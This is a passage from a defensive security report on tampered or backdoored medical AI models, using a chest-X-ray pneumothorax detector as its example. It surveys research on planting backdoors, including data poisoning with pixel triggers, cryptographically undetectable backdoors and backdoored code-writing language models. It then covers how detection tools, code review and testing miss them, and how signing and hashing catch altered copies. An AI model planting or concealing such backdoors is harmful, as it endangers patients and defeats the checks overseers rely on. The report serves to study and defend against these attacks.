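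Other employees, such as the technician Abtahi and colleagues describe, can only poison the training data, and public code makes little difference to that.

A hospital that builds its own detector from a public repository may be more exposed to insiders, because in a small team the same person might download, adapt, test and install the model without anyone else seeing the change. A larger vendor also has insiders, but it would normally divide those jobs among several people. The hospital's added risk does not come from attackers reading the code.

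### A vendor acting for money

The clearest documented case of someone turning clinical software against patients' interests involved the software's maker, Practice Fusion. The company sold doctors' offices in the US an electronic health record system that also displayed alerts advising doctors on treatment.

In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain treatment. The alert was meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which are strong, long-acting painkillers with a high risk of addiction. Practice Fusion let drug companies help design alerts and choose which patients would trigger them. Doctors who saw the advice could not tell that a manufacturer had paid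 for it.

The people who changed the software were authorised to change it, so this wasn't tampering in the strict sense, and checks for unauthorised changes would have found nothing wrong. Practice Fusion also didn't need public code. If its alert rules had been public, a pharmacist or a rival company might have noticed that they departed from accepted treatment guidelines, but wouldn't have learned about the payment from them.

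The case also suggests that profit is a more plausible motive than a wish to hurt strangers. A model that recommends slightly too much of one product can earn someone a lot of money, and people who work for the vendor are best placed to make that change.

### Breaking in through a flaw

An attacker can avoid all of these routes by breaking into the computer where the model runs, and published code may help them find a way in.

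In November 2026, attackers targeted OpenEMR, a free health record system with public source code. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use it. ThreatRoundup's *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (2026) reports that decoy OpenEMR servers set up by the security company VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks between 9 and 27 November. The first came one day after a list of new flaws was published. The attackers stole database passwords and installed programs that let them return.

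It is hard to tell how much the public code contributed. The flaw reports showed attackers where to look, and all the recorded attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a few people may have been responsible for most of them. That month, hackers also took full control of a university server through a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images in AI research, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

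Closed medical products have flaws too. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products from 117 vendors. Working attack methods were publicly available for 160 of the vulnerabilities.

### Has an altered model harmed a patient?

There appears to be no documented case of an altered copy of a published clinical model harming a patient, or even a confirmed case of one reaching a clinic. Abtahi and colleagues, who are more worried about poisoned medical models than most, describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Practice Fusion and Contec are real cases, but both involved closed products, not altered copies of public models.

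How reassuring the lack of reports is depends on how likely each case of harm would be to be discovered and reported. Suppose there had been 20 independent cases, each with a 10% chance of being discovered and reported. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that 20 cases had not happened. If the chance of discovery and reporting were only 1% per case, the chance of hearing about none would be about 82%, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

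Nobody knows what share of these attacks are discovered, but there are reasons to think it is low. In March, PyPI removed malicious releases of LiteLLM within hours, but those releases sent stolen data to an outside server, which security staff know how to look for. An altered detector that gives a few patients a low score sends no data out. A radiologist who later found the collapsed lung would probably take the miss for an ordinary error, since all models make some. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored model would typically run for 6 to 24 months before anyone noticed. Their estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but if it is about right, some attacks from 2025 and 2026 would not have been noticed yet.

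Official reports of harm might not help much to detect tampering either. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of reports the FDA receives about devices with machine learning, in which more than 80% of the events involved problems capturing data. A missed diagnosis caused by tampering would look like any other missed diagnosis unless somebody examined the software.

Another possible explanation for the lack of cases is that few hospitals run models downloaded from public repositories, so attackers have had few targets. If so, the lack of cases is a poor guide to what would happen if the practice became common.

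The evidence makes a large wave of undetected attacks unlikely, though it can't rule out a few. It also doesn't support the claim that attackers are already using published clinical models in this way. Anyone who wants to withhold code because of this danger has to cite attacks on other kinds of software as evidence, and the usual aim of those attacks has been theft.

### A certified product or a public repository

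Suppose one hospital buys an FDA-authorised pneumothorax detector and another builds its own from the university's repository.

The first hospital doesn't search model-sharing sites, so it is unlikely to download a look-alike by mistake. Its vendor chooses the libraries and would normally test a fixed set of them before shipping, which allows time for a malicious release to be discovered. But the hospital has to trust the vendor, usually without seeing the code, and a successful attack on the vendor could reach every customer. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, a poisoned commercial model affects 50 to 200 institutions and goes undetected for more than a year.

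Authorisation is also weaker evidence of security than a hospital might assume. By December 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use machine learning. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of these authorisations and found that over 65% either described no security assessment or described one they considered inadequate. Some manufacturers may have done good security work that they left out of the summaries. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, and recent ones do so more often.

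The second hospital has to defend itself against every route. Its staff must find the right repository, choose the libraries and decide when to update. In the March attack, people who installed LiteLLM with the usual command and didn't specify a version could receive the malicious one. People who used the company's official ready-made package were safe because it specified the exact version of each library. A hospital can also specify exact versions with little effort, if somebody there knows to do it.

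An altered copy would probably get into the second hospital more easily. This is a reason for hospitals to be careful about how they install models, but only a weak reason to keep the code secret, because a hospital can buy a certified product whose code is public. For example, the developers of Tidepool Loop, an FDA-cleared program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, publish its source code. Mitra and colleagues list it as the dosing software in Twiist, an insulin delivery system that the FDA approved in 2025. Twiist doesn't use machine learning, but a vendor could supply a pneumothorax detector in the same way. Anyone could read the code, and the hospital would still get its copy from a company that had tested it.

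## Whether review and testing reveal an altered model

Before a hospital starts using a pneumothorax detector, its staff or its supplier can read the code, test the detector on X-rays and examine the weights. Harish and colleagues answer the danger of malicious copies by arguing that open code makes tampering transparent. Their argument depends on at least one of these three checks working. Each check can catch some alterations, and most work much better when the person checking also has the original model.

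### Reading the code

Reviewers can easily spot some alterations, such as a line in the alert code that raises the threshold for patients over 80. A backdoor in the model definition is harder to recognise because an attacker can build it from the same arithmetic operations as the rest of the network.

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could find backdoors of this kind. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral candidates. In the first part of the study, participants spent a minute on each of two model definitions and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two contained a backdoor, they chose that one 12 times out of 36. They mostly gave simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons.

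The researchers then warned the participants that the definitions might contain backdoors, explained what they do and allowed two minutes per file. Participants looked at backdoored definitions 30 times and found the backdoor 11 times, or 37%. (The paper gives the total as 10, but its results for the six networks add up to 11, and only 11 gives 37%.) Eight of the 11 successes came from two of the networks. With a third network, one attempt in eight succeeded.

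The 37% figure in Langford and colleagues' study is a share of viewings, not of people. The participants came from a university department, and nearly half were undergraduates. Childress and colleagues therefore misstate the result when they cite the study as showing that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the backdoor. Langford and colleagues themselves call their results anecdotal.

False alarms are as much of a problem as misses. Participants suspected something in 10 of their 25 viewings of clean definitions. If a hospital's reviewers did equally well on 100 definitions, one of which had a backdoor, they would have a 37% chance of finding it and would also suspect about 40 of the clean ones. Participants most often raised false alarms about a routine piece of code that downloads trained weights from an outside address. The suspicion is reasonable, because whoever controls that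 address can change the weights.

Two minutes is very little time to review a file that can run to thousands of lines. Briglia and colleagues gave their 14 participants, including ten doctoral students and three people from industry, 15 minutes and an easier task. Participants received a clean and a backdoored definition of each of two models that handle both images and text, and chose the version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other.

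After participants received a warning and five more minutes, one of them found one of the two backdoors. Nobody found the other, and several people marked harmless code as suspicious. This is also a small study, but its participants were given the right files, while a hospital's reviewer would have to find them among everything else in the release.

Participants in both studies did not know which file was the original, and they treated the differences between the two files as matters of style or as extra features. A reviewer who knows which version is genuine can use an ordinary comparison tool to list the changed lines. Briglia and colleagues' backdoors changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file, so the tool would list perhaps 10 to 15 lines in a file of 1,000. The reviewer would still have to judge what those lines do.

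A reviewer who has no original model to compare against can still narrow the search. Langford and colleagues note that a backdoor in the model's definition has to read something whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw image or the final score. In the X-ray model, a reviewer could therefore trace the image from the file to the first trainable layer, and the score from the last layer to the alert, and check that no other code uses either. This wouldn't reveal a backdoor created by a poisoned loss calculation, because that backdoor is in the weights.

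Software can do some of the code review, with mixed results so far. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored definitions to two free chatbots. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, while ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found none. Both models are several generations old, so the test is a poor guide to what a current model would find. The chat templates that Fogel and colleagues altered also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

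### Testing on ordinary patients

A hospital that can't judge the code can still test the detector on X-rays with known diagnoses. This gives a good estimate of average accuracy but little information about rare failures.

Suppose an altered model fails on 1 patient in 10,000. A test on 1,000 patients has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one failure, because the chance of including none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. To have a 95% chance, the hospital would need to test the model on about 30,000 patients, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the failure rate.

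A test can trigger the fault without the testers recognising it. Every detector misses some collapsed lungs, so one more miss in a test of 30,000 patients would look like the others.

The earlier example of a pacemaker as a natural trigger shows how checking results separately for patients with that pacemaker can help. The detector normally catches 90% of collapsed lungs, but the altered version misses every case with the chosen pacemaker, which appears in 2% of them. In a test on 150 collapsed lungs, an unaltered detector would miss about 15 and the altered one about 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But about three of the 150 patients would have the pacemaker, and the altered detector would miss all three. An unaltered detector would miss all three in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

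A tester who sorts the results by type of device has a good chance of noticing a problem, but it is hard to know which feature to sort by. Someone who tried 1,000 features, each shared by three patients, would expect about one of them to look this bad by chance. A result like this is a reason to collect more X-rays of patients with that pacemaker, which would soon show whether it was due to chance.

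If the trigger is artificial, ordinary X-rays may never contain it, however many the hospital tests. Testing every possible trigger isn't feasible either. Nine pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, allow 256⁹ combinations, or nearly five billion trillion, at a single position in the image.

Experiments on chest X-rays confirm that a model with such a backdoor can still be accurate on ordinary images. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained small networks to recognise pneumonia after adding a white square to some of the training images and changing their labels. With 1% of the images poisoned, the square produced the attacker's answer 98.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for networks trained on clean data. At 5%, the square worked 99.9% of the time and ordinary accuracy was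 86.2%. Ordinary accuracy fell noticeably only at 10%, to an average of 75.6%, and it varied widely between runs.

A hospital that has the genuine model can run a more sensitive test by giving both copies the same X-rays and comparing individual scores instead of overall accuracy. Two identical copies on the same computer should agree almost exactly. If an attacker fine-tuned the weights, many scores would differ slightly, say 0.90 instead of 0.91, even on X-rays without the trigger. But a precise backdoor in the model definition would pass this test too, because it returns the original score when the trigger is absent.

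### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Even well-chosen test images won't always expose an altered model, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed how to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but which a program can check without that key. The altered model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. A tester who can submit inputs to both the original and the altered model can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

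The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most experts accept, and that the tester sees only the model's answers. The signature check must be inside the model, so someone with the code and weights might find it even though no amount of testing would reveal it. This is an argument for openness, although reviewers who struggle to recognise a short trigger detector might not recognise a signature check either.

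Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, for a tester who has the complete model and its training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model. One is Random Fourier Features, a method that multiplies the input by a grid of random numbers, adds a random offset to each result and takes the cosine. Only the final step, a weighted sum of the cosines, learns from data. If g is one row of the grid, x is the input and b is the offset, the feature for that row is

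cos(2π(g·x + b))

The attacker picks a secret change to the input, k, and chooses the grid so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half for every row g. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(36°), or about 0.81, before the change and cos(216°), or about −0.81, after it. Since all the features change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

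The altered grid still looks random. To tell it from an unaltered one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof for the other kind of model, a network with one hidden layer of random weights, relies on a different problem that is also believed to be hard. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Random Fourier Features attack with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between the altered models and clean ones.

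### How far the proofs reach

A modern pneumothorax detector has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the stronger proof doesn't apply to such a model. The proof compares the altered weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. A change in one layer must also still have its effect after passing through all the later ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks and reports that defences that examine the weights failed in its experiments, but it gives no full proof for these networks.

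Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power would rarely be enough to tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner change an input heavily while the output stays almost the same. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random grid of numbers that compresses the input, the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. An ordinary X-ray network doesn't meet the condition on the first layer.

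Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 attack on Random Fourier Features that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the secret key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the attacker's. The backdoor may be undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over someone who searches for a misleading input without the key.

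Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors from mislabelled training data can't have this kind of protection. If a training program can learn the attacker's rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. This could help a hospital that has already collected X-rays affected by a trigger, but it doesn't help anyone notice the backdoor, because the defender needs those examples first.

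The stronger proofs concern a dishonest developer who trains the model and hands it over. A stranger who alters the university's published model has much less protection from detection, because anyone with both weights files can see that they differ. If the university itself were dishonest, there would be no honest file for comparison.

An outsider with the code, the images and the random numbers could repeat the university's training and check that it produces the published weights, but this might not reveal a backdoor. The attack on Random Fourier Features follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers, and the backdoor remains hidden even after the developer reveals them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the person checking should supply the random numbers, or that several parties should generate them together.

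### Detection tools and their error rates

Attackers may not use provably undetectable backdoors, and researchers have built tools that find more ordinary ones. Three studies from 2026 show how much the performance of these tools depends on the resources available to the defender.

Tamang's tool looks for poisoned images in the training data. It records how the trained network represents each image internally, then splits the images under each label into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, the tool flags the smaller group, because poisoned images tend to cluster together. It can combine this result with that of a second method, which looks for unusual directions in the same data.

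Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined a small language model that writes code. When a secret phrase appeared in the request, backdoored versions wrote code that contacted the wrong web address. A script compared each version's weights with the original's and produced a one-page list of the words that the update affected most. A large language model then read this list and a description of the update's intended effect, and judged whether the update did anything else that mattered for security.

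Briglia and colleagues monitored a model while it was running. Their tool measures how much the model's internal values change from one layer to the next, learns the usual pattern from clean inputs, and flags inputs that depart from it.

| Tool | What the defender needs | Altered items found | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang, grouping of chest X-rays | All the training images | At least 99.5% of poisoned images | None of 4,708 images |
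| Bulut, summary of weight changes | Original weights and some clean updates | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 updates (2.2%) |
| Briglia and colleagues, image search | Access to the running model and clean inputs | 1,386 of 1,500 inputs (92.4%) | 9.9% of inputs |
| Briglia and colleagues, questions about images | Access to the running model and clean inputs | 500 of 500 inputs | 2.6% of inputs |

The chest X-ray result is the most relevant to the pneumothorax detector. When Tamang combined the two methods into one score, the AUC was at least 0.996, meaning a poisoned image almost always scored higher than a clean one. But the images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the same tool failed badly on ordinary photographs. When 10% of the photographs were poisoned, the grouping method flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

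The tool probably missed the poisoned images because there were too many of them. It flags a group only if the group contains at most 35% of the images in a category. The collection had ten categories of 5,000 photographs each, and poisoning 10% of it moved about 5,000 more images into the attacker's chosen category, so poisoned images made up about half of that category.

A hospital that downloads a finished detector usually can't use Tamang's method, because it doesn't have the training images. Patient privacy may well prevent the university from publishing them. The method would also find nothing in the stored images if the attacker had poisoned the training code instead.

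Bulut's tool needs only the weights, but it is easier to evade. It missed all 48 backdoored adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the web address. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the tool. Because the tool interprets changes as words, it might help check a language model that summarises patient notes, but it couldn't check a detector that returns only a score.

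Running the model worked at least as well as reading its weights for detecting backdoors. In another test, Bulut ran the original and updated models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the update had made more likely. From that list, the same language model detected 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. A crude backdoor can therefore be detectable even when its trigger is absent, though a precise one in the model definition would not be.

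When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor. At Bulut's error rates, a hospital group that checked 1,000 updates would expect about 22 false alarms and have an 85% chance of catching the real backdoor. Only about one alarm in 27 would be real. The group could investigate 23 alarms over several years, but Briglia and colleagues' tool checks every input to the model. If a radiology department asked a model 1,000 questions a day, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would mean 26 false alarms a day, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

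Unlike testing before installation, that tool can catch the trigger when it first appears. It also identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases involving questions about images, so staff would know where to look.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to remove backdoors without first detecting them. It compares this to washing hands without checking for germs, which removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

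The user can avoid giving the model the suspicious input directly. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but an altered model answers 0 when the input is 7. The user can split 7 at random into 2 and 5, get the answers 6 and 15, and add them to get 21. The user then repeats this with other random splits and combines the results, so an occasional bad answer doesn't matter. The attacker can't prepare for this, because the model never receives the targeted input.

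The method works without access to the code or weights, even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the true answers must follow, at least approximately, one of a few mathematical patterns, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Diagnoses from X-rays probably don't follow such a pattern. No known rule lets a hospital work out whether a patient has a collapsed lung by combining the scores of two other images.

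A rougher approach is to alter the image slightly before the model scores it, in the hope of disabling the trigger. The 2022 paper analyses random noise and finds that the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. If the trigger is a pacemaker, it would presumably still work after any noise that left the collapsed lung visible.

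Langford and colleagues instead add small layers before and after the suspect network and train them on clean data. These layers distort the exact pattern that triggers the backdoor. In their experiments, this disrupted backdoors in the model definition with little loss of accuracy. A hospital could try the same with its own labelled X-rays, but it would then have to retest the modified detector.

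### What openness adds to detection

The usual argument for openness is that many people can inspect the code, but 50 readers may do little better than one if an attack is too subtle for almost anyone to recognise. In Briglia and colleagues' study, 14 people who had received a warning each had two backdoors to find. One of the 28 attempts succeeded, or about 4%, and nobody found the second backdoor. If each reader of a public repository had an independent 4% chance of noticing a backdoor, 50 readers would together have an 87% chance, but their chances aren't independent because they all depend on how subtle the backdoor is.

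This calculation also applies only to the copy that people read. Suppose 50 researchers study the university's repository while an attacker offers an altered version under a similar name. Their work shows that the original is probably sound, but none of them has seen the altered version. If one hospital downloads it and one person there looks at the code, the chance of noticing the backdoor is again about 4%. Harish and colleagues' claim that open code makes tampering transparent is therefore true only if somebody compares the two versions.

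Backdoors can be much easier to detect when a clean model is available for comparison. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model examined the weights of 17 backdoored models. It flagged only 2 when it examined them one at a time, but picked out all 17 when each was paired with a clean model trained for the same purpose. The paired task was easier because one model in each pair always had a backdoor, but random guessing would get all 17 right only about once in 131,000 tries.

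Nobody seems to have measured how much public code reduces the share of altered medical models that a hospital's checks miss (the ratio M₁/M₀ in the formula for added risk). The evidence suggests that this ratio depends much more on the hospital's habits than on the developer's decision to publish. Publication could reduce the missed share to almost nothing for attacks that change the files after release, provided the hospital always compares its copy with the original. At a hospital that never makes this comparison, the ratio would be close to 1, and publication would do little to offset any extra attacks it attracts.

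Comparing a model with the original doesn't help if the original already contains a backdoor, for example because someone poisoned the university's training code. Outside readers are more useful in this case, since they may find the altered code in the repository. If the university has deleted that code, or the attacker poisoned only the training images, readers have only the weights to examine for signs of the backdoor, and the weights look normal.

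A vendor can also let customers check their copies without publishing any code, by giving them a short fingerprint of each approved file. A hospital could then tell that a file had changed, but it would depend on the vendor to explain the change. If the original were public, the hospital or anyone it hired could compare the two versions and run both on past patients' X-rays to find out who might have been harmed.

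## Proving that the copy in use is the approved one

A hospital that knows exactly which model files were approved can check whether the files it runs are identical to them. It doesn't need to understand a change to detect it, so the check detects even a backdoor added after approval that no reviewer would recognise. This works as well for public code as for secret code, because the only secrets involved are the keys developers use to sign their files.

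### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, returns 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Its hash for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's millions of weights alters the hash just as completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and random guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries.

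FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns manufacturers not to use cyclic redundancy checks, a simple kind of fingerprint, for security. These checks catch accidental damage to a file, but an attacker can adjust an altered file until it passes.

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but the hospital still needs the approved model's hash to compare against. If it copies the hash from the page where it downloads the model, an attacker who controls that page can replace both the model and the hash.

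A digital signature solves part of this problem. The university keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Suppose the hash of a file is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The university raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. The hospital raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the file so that its hash is 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails.

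An attacker needs the 7 to forge a signature, and can easily work it out from the factors of 33. Real keys of this kind use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The file can still be harmful, and the hospital still needs a trustworthy copy of the public key, for example from the contract or a phone call. A signature also stays valid after developers find a flaw in the signed version, so an attacker could offer the hospital that old version. The FDA therefore recommends signing version numbers as well and preventing downgrades.

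### Signing a whole release

Checking the signature on only one of a model's files won't detect changes to the others. If an attacker combined the university's genuine weights with an altered model definition, a signature on the weights would still be valid.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that covers the whole release. The signing program calculates a hash for every file, including weights and settings, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. By checking the signature, a hospital can tell that all the files belong together.

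The signature stops matching as soon as anyone changes the model, even for a good reason. If a hospital fine-tunes the detector on its own X-rays, it has to calculate new hashes and sign the result itself. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that repeating this work is slow for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. But an X-ray network with 8 million weights takes up only about 32 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in under a second.

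### Rebuilding the file from its source

If the university publishes readable code but the hospital receives a compiled program, a signature on the program doesn't show that it came from the published code. A reproducible build can show this. The developer records the source, the tools and their settings so precisely that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. If the hash of an outsider's file matches the official one, nobody added anything during the official build, unless the outsider's tools were compromised in the same way.

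That exception matters because of the compiler backdoors Childress and colleagues describe. Two people who use the same corrupted compiler would get the same corrupted file, so their hashes would match.

Reproducible builds work well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites continuous tests in which over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, could be rebuilt exactly. The paper then examines language models that volunteers and companies have compressed to run on ordinary computers by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The original developer may have signed the full-size weights, but users run the compressed file, which usually comes from someone else.

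None of 198 popular Hugging Face repositories of compressed models recorded enough about the build for an outsider to repeat it. Nineteen listed the version of the compression program, but none listed the processor type or the full compiler settings.

Such details can change the weights. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With rounding to two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12 comes to 1.6 in the first case (1.56 rounded) and 1.5 in the second (1.44 rounds to 1.4, and 1.4 + 0.12 = 1.52 rounds to 1.5). The differences in practice are much smaller, but they can still lead the compression program to store different numbers.

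Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed model files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they could reproduce one. After they worked out two details that the models' makers hadn't written down, the rounding behaviour and the precision used for each part of the network, they could reproduce seven on one common type of processor.

Without an exact match, legitimate differences are hard to tell from tampering. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests could detect random changes to more than about 0.2% of the weights, but they did not detect a targeted edit. A supplier that compresses the pneumothorax detector to run on a small computer beside the scanner would face the same problem, and could avoid it by recording the build.

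Training a model is much harder to repeat exactly than compressing it, so a reproducible build usually starts from the finished weights. Such a build can't show that those weights are free of backdoors.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the libraries and other components in a product, with their versions. When somebody reports a dangerous version of MONAI or LiteLLM, hospital staff can search their lists to find out quickly whether the hospital is affected, instead of asking every vendor, but the lists don't show that any file is genuine.

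The search works only if both the list and the flaw report are accurate. MONAI's mistaken notice would have misled even a hospital with a perfect list, and the lists are often far from perfect. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that consistency between the tools that make them was as low as 7.84% to 12.77% for package detection.

### Checks at start-up

A hospital that checks a model only at installation won't notice later changes. It can repeat the check each time the model loads, but an intruder who controls the server could alter the checking program so that it always reports success.

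A hardware-backed check starts with the computer's built-in start-up code, which is harder to change than ordinary software. This code checks the signature on the next program to load, that program checks the one after it, and so on until a trusted program checks the model's files. The computer stops if any signature is wrong.

Some computers also have a security chip that keeps a record of what has loaded. Each time a program loads, the chip combines the old record r with the hash h of the new program and stores

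r′ = H(r, h)

where H is the hash function. Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value, so an intruder can't erase the trace of an altered program until the machine restarts. The chip can sign the record and send it to another computer, which compares it with the expected value. This lets a hospital's security office check a server without trusting what the server's own software reports.

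The FDA recommends that devices verify their software and configuration before running them, and use hardware-based protection where possible. Even with that protection, the check covers only what the computer loaded at start-up. Until the next restart, it would miss flipped bits in memory and changes to any settings file that the program rereads while running.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes a similar gap in a widely used system for running models on servers. The proposed check runs when the system first sets up the model, so if the main program crashes and restarts by itself, it reloads the stored files without checking them again. Kliukovkin also found that, for very large files, calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

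### Catching the altered threshold

These controls can protect the pneumothorax detector from the one-line change that raised its alert threshold.

The university puts the code, weights and settings in one folder, calculates a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes. The hospital obtains the public key separately, checks the signature and every hash, and tests the detector on its own X-rays. It then records the approved version. A trusted program on the server repeats the signature and hash checks at every start.

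If an intruder later edits the threshold, the hash of that file won't match the list at the next start, and the detector won't run. Putting the new hash in the list would invalidate the university's signature, and the hospital's program rejects a list signed with any other key. The remaining option is to alter the checking program, which the hardware-backed check is meant to prevent.

When the detector stops, radiologists read X-rays in the usual order. This failure is tolerable because the software only moves urgent images up the queue. Stopping would be worse for a program that controls an insulin pump, so its designers would need a safe fallback.

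Hospitals may also have good reasons to change the threshold, as Rudolph and colleagues did to catch more disease. The university's signature can't cover a value that each hospital chooses, so each hospital needs to sign its own settings, preferably with a key that the server's administrator can't use alone. An administrator who could use the key alone could raise the threshold and approve the change without anyone else seeing it.

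### Changes that get through

The table shows which attacks each of three levels of checking would stop, assuming the attacker presents the altered model as the university's and can't alter the checking program.

| Attack | Signed weights, checked at installation | Whole release signed, checked at installation | Whole release signed, checked at every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold in a downloaded copy | Missed | Caught | Caught |
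| Genuine weights with an altered model definition | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Higher threshold set on the hospital's server later | Missed | Missed | Caught at the next start |
| Bits flipped in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| New version signed with the university's stolen key | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Backdoor in the university's original | Missed | Missed | Missed |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and that other people then change the templates and settings that accompany them. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack the paper studies, but this practice is rare on open model-sharing sites. Mitra and colleagues also mention compromised configuration files as a way to change a medical model's parameters.

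A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the signature on the malicious version is valid. The signature is also valid when an attacker takes over a project's release system, as in the second of the two 2026 attacks on LiteLLM. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the danger by replacing the permanent key with one that is valid only briefly. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore ties each key to the developer's online identity and records its use in a public log. Developers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. A thief who takes over a developer's online account could still sign, but the signature would appear in the log.

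The hospital can accept only versions whose hash it has approved, in addition to requiring a valid signature. A malicious new version would then fail the check even if its signature was genuine. Somebody has to approve every update, which takes staff time and delays security fixes at hospitals that are already slow to install them. For a detector that changes once or twice a year, the extra work seems worth it.

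A check of this kind can't detect a backdoor that was already in the original. The university might sign the file in good faith, and every hospital would confirm that it had the right one. Only code review and testing could then reveal the problem.

### How many models carry signatures

The tools for signing models are fairly mature, but a signature protects users only if someone checks it, and few people seem to. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue. The OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind the signing standard, describes a prototype that automatically signs models as they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Kliukovkin noted in July 2026 that checking NVIDIA's signatures at the point of use was still manual.

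There seems to be no recent count of how many models on Hugging Face carry signatures. Fogel and colleagues found more than 1.8 million GGUF files there in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, and report that guarantees about where the bundled chat templates came from are largely absent. Software developers have had signing tools for much longer than model developers, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of the 5.87 billion recorded changes to software projects it examined.

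There appears to be no public figure for how many medical AI vendors sign their updates. The FDA recommends signing, so some vendors may well do it without advertising it. A hospital would have to ask each vendor whether it signs the weights and settings as well as the program, and whether the product checks those signatures every time it starts.

### What US law requires

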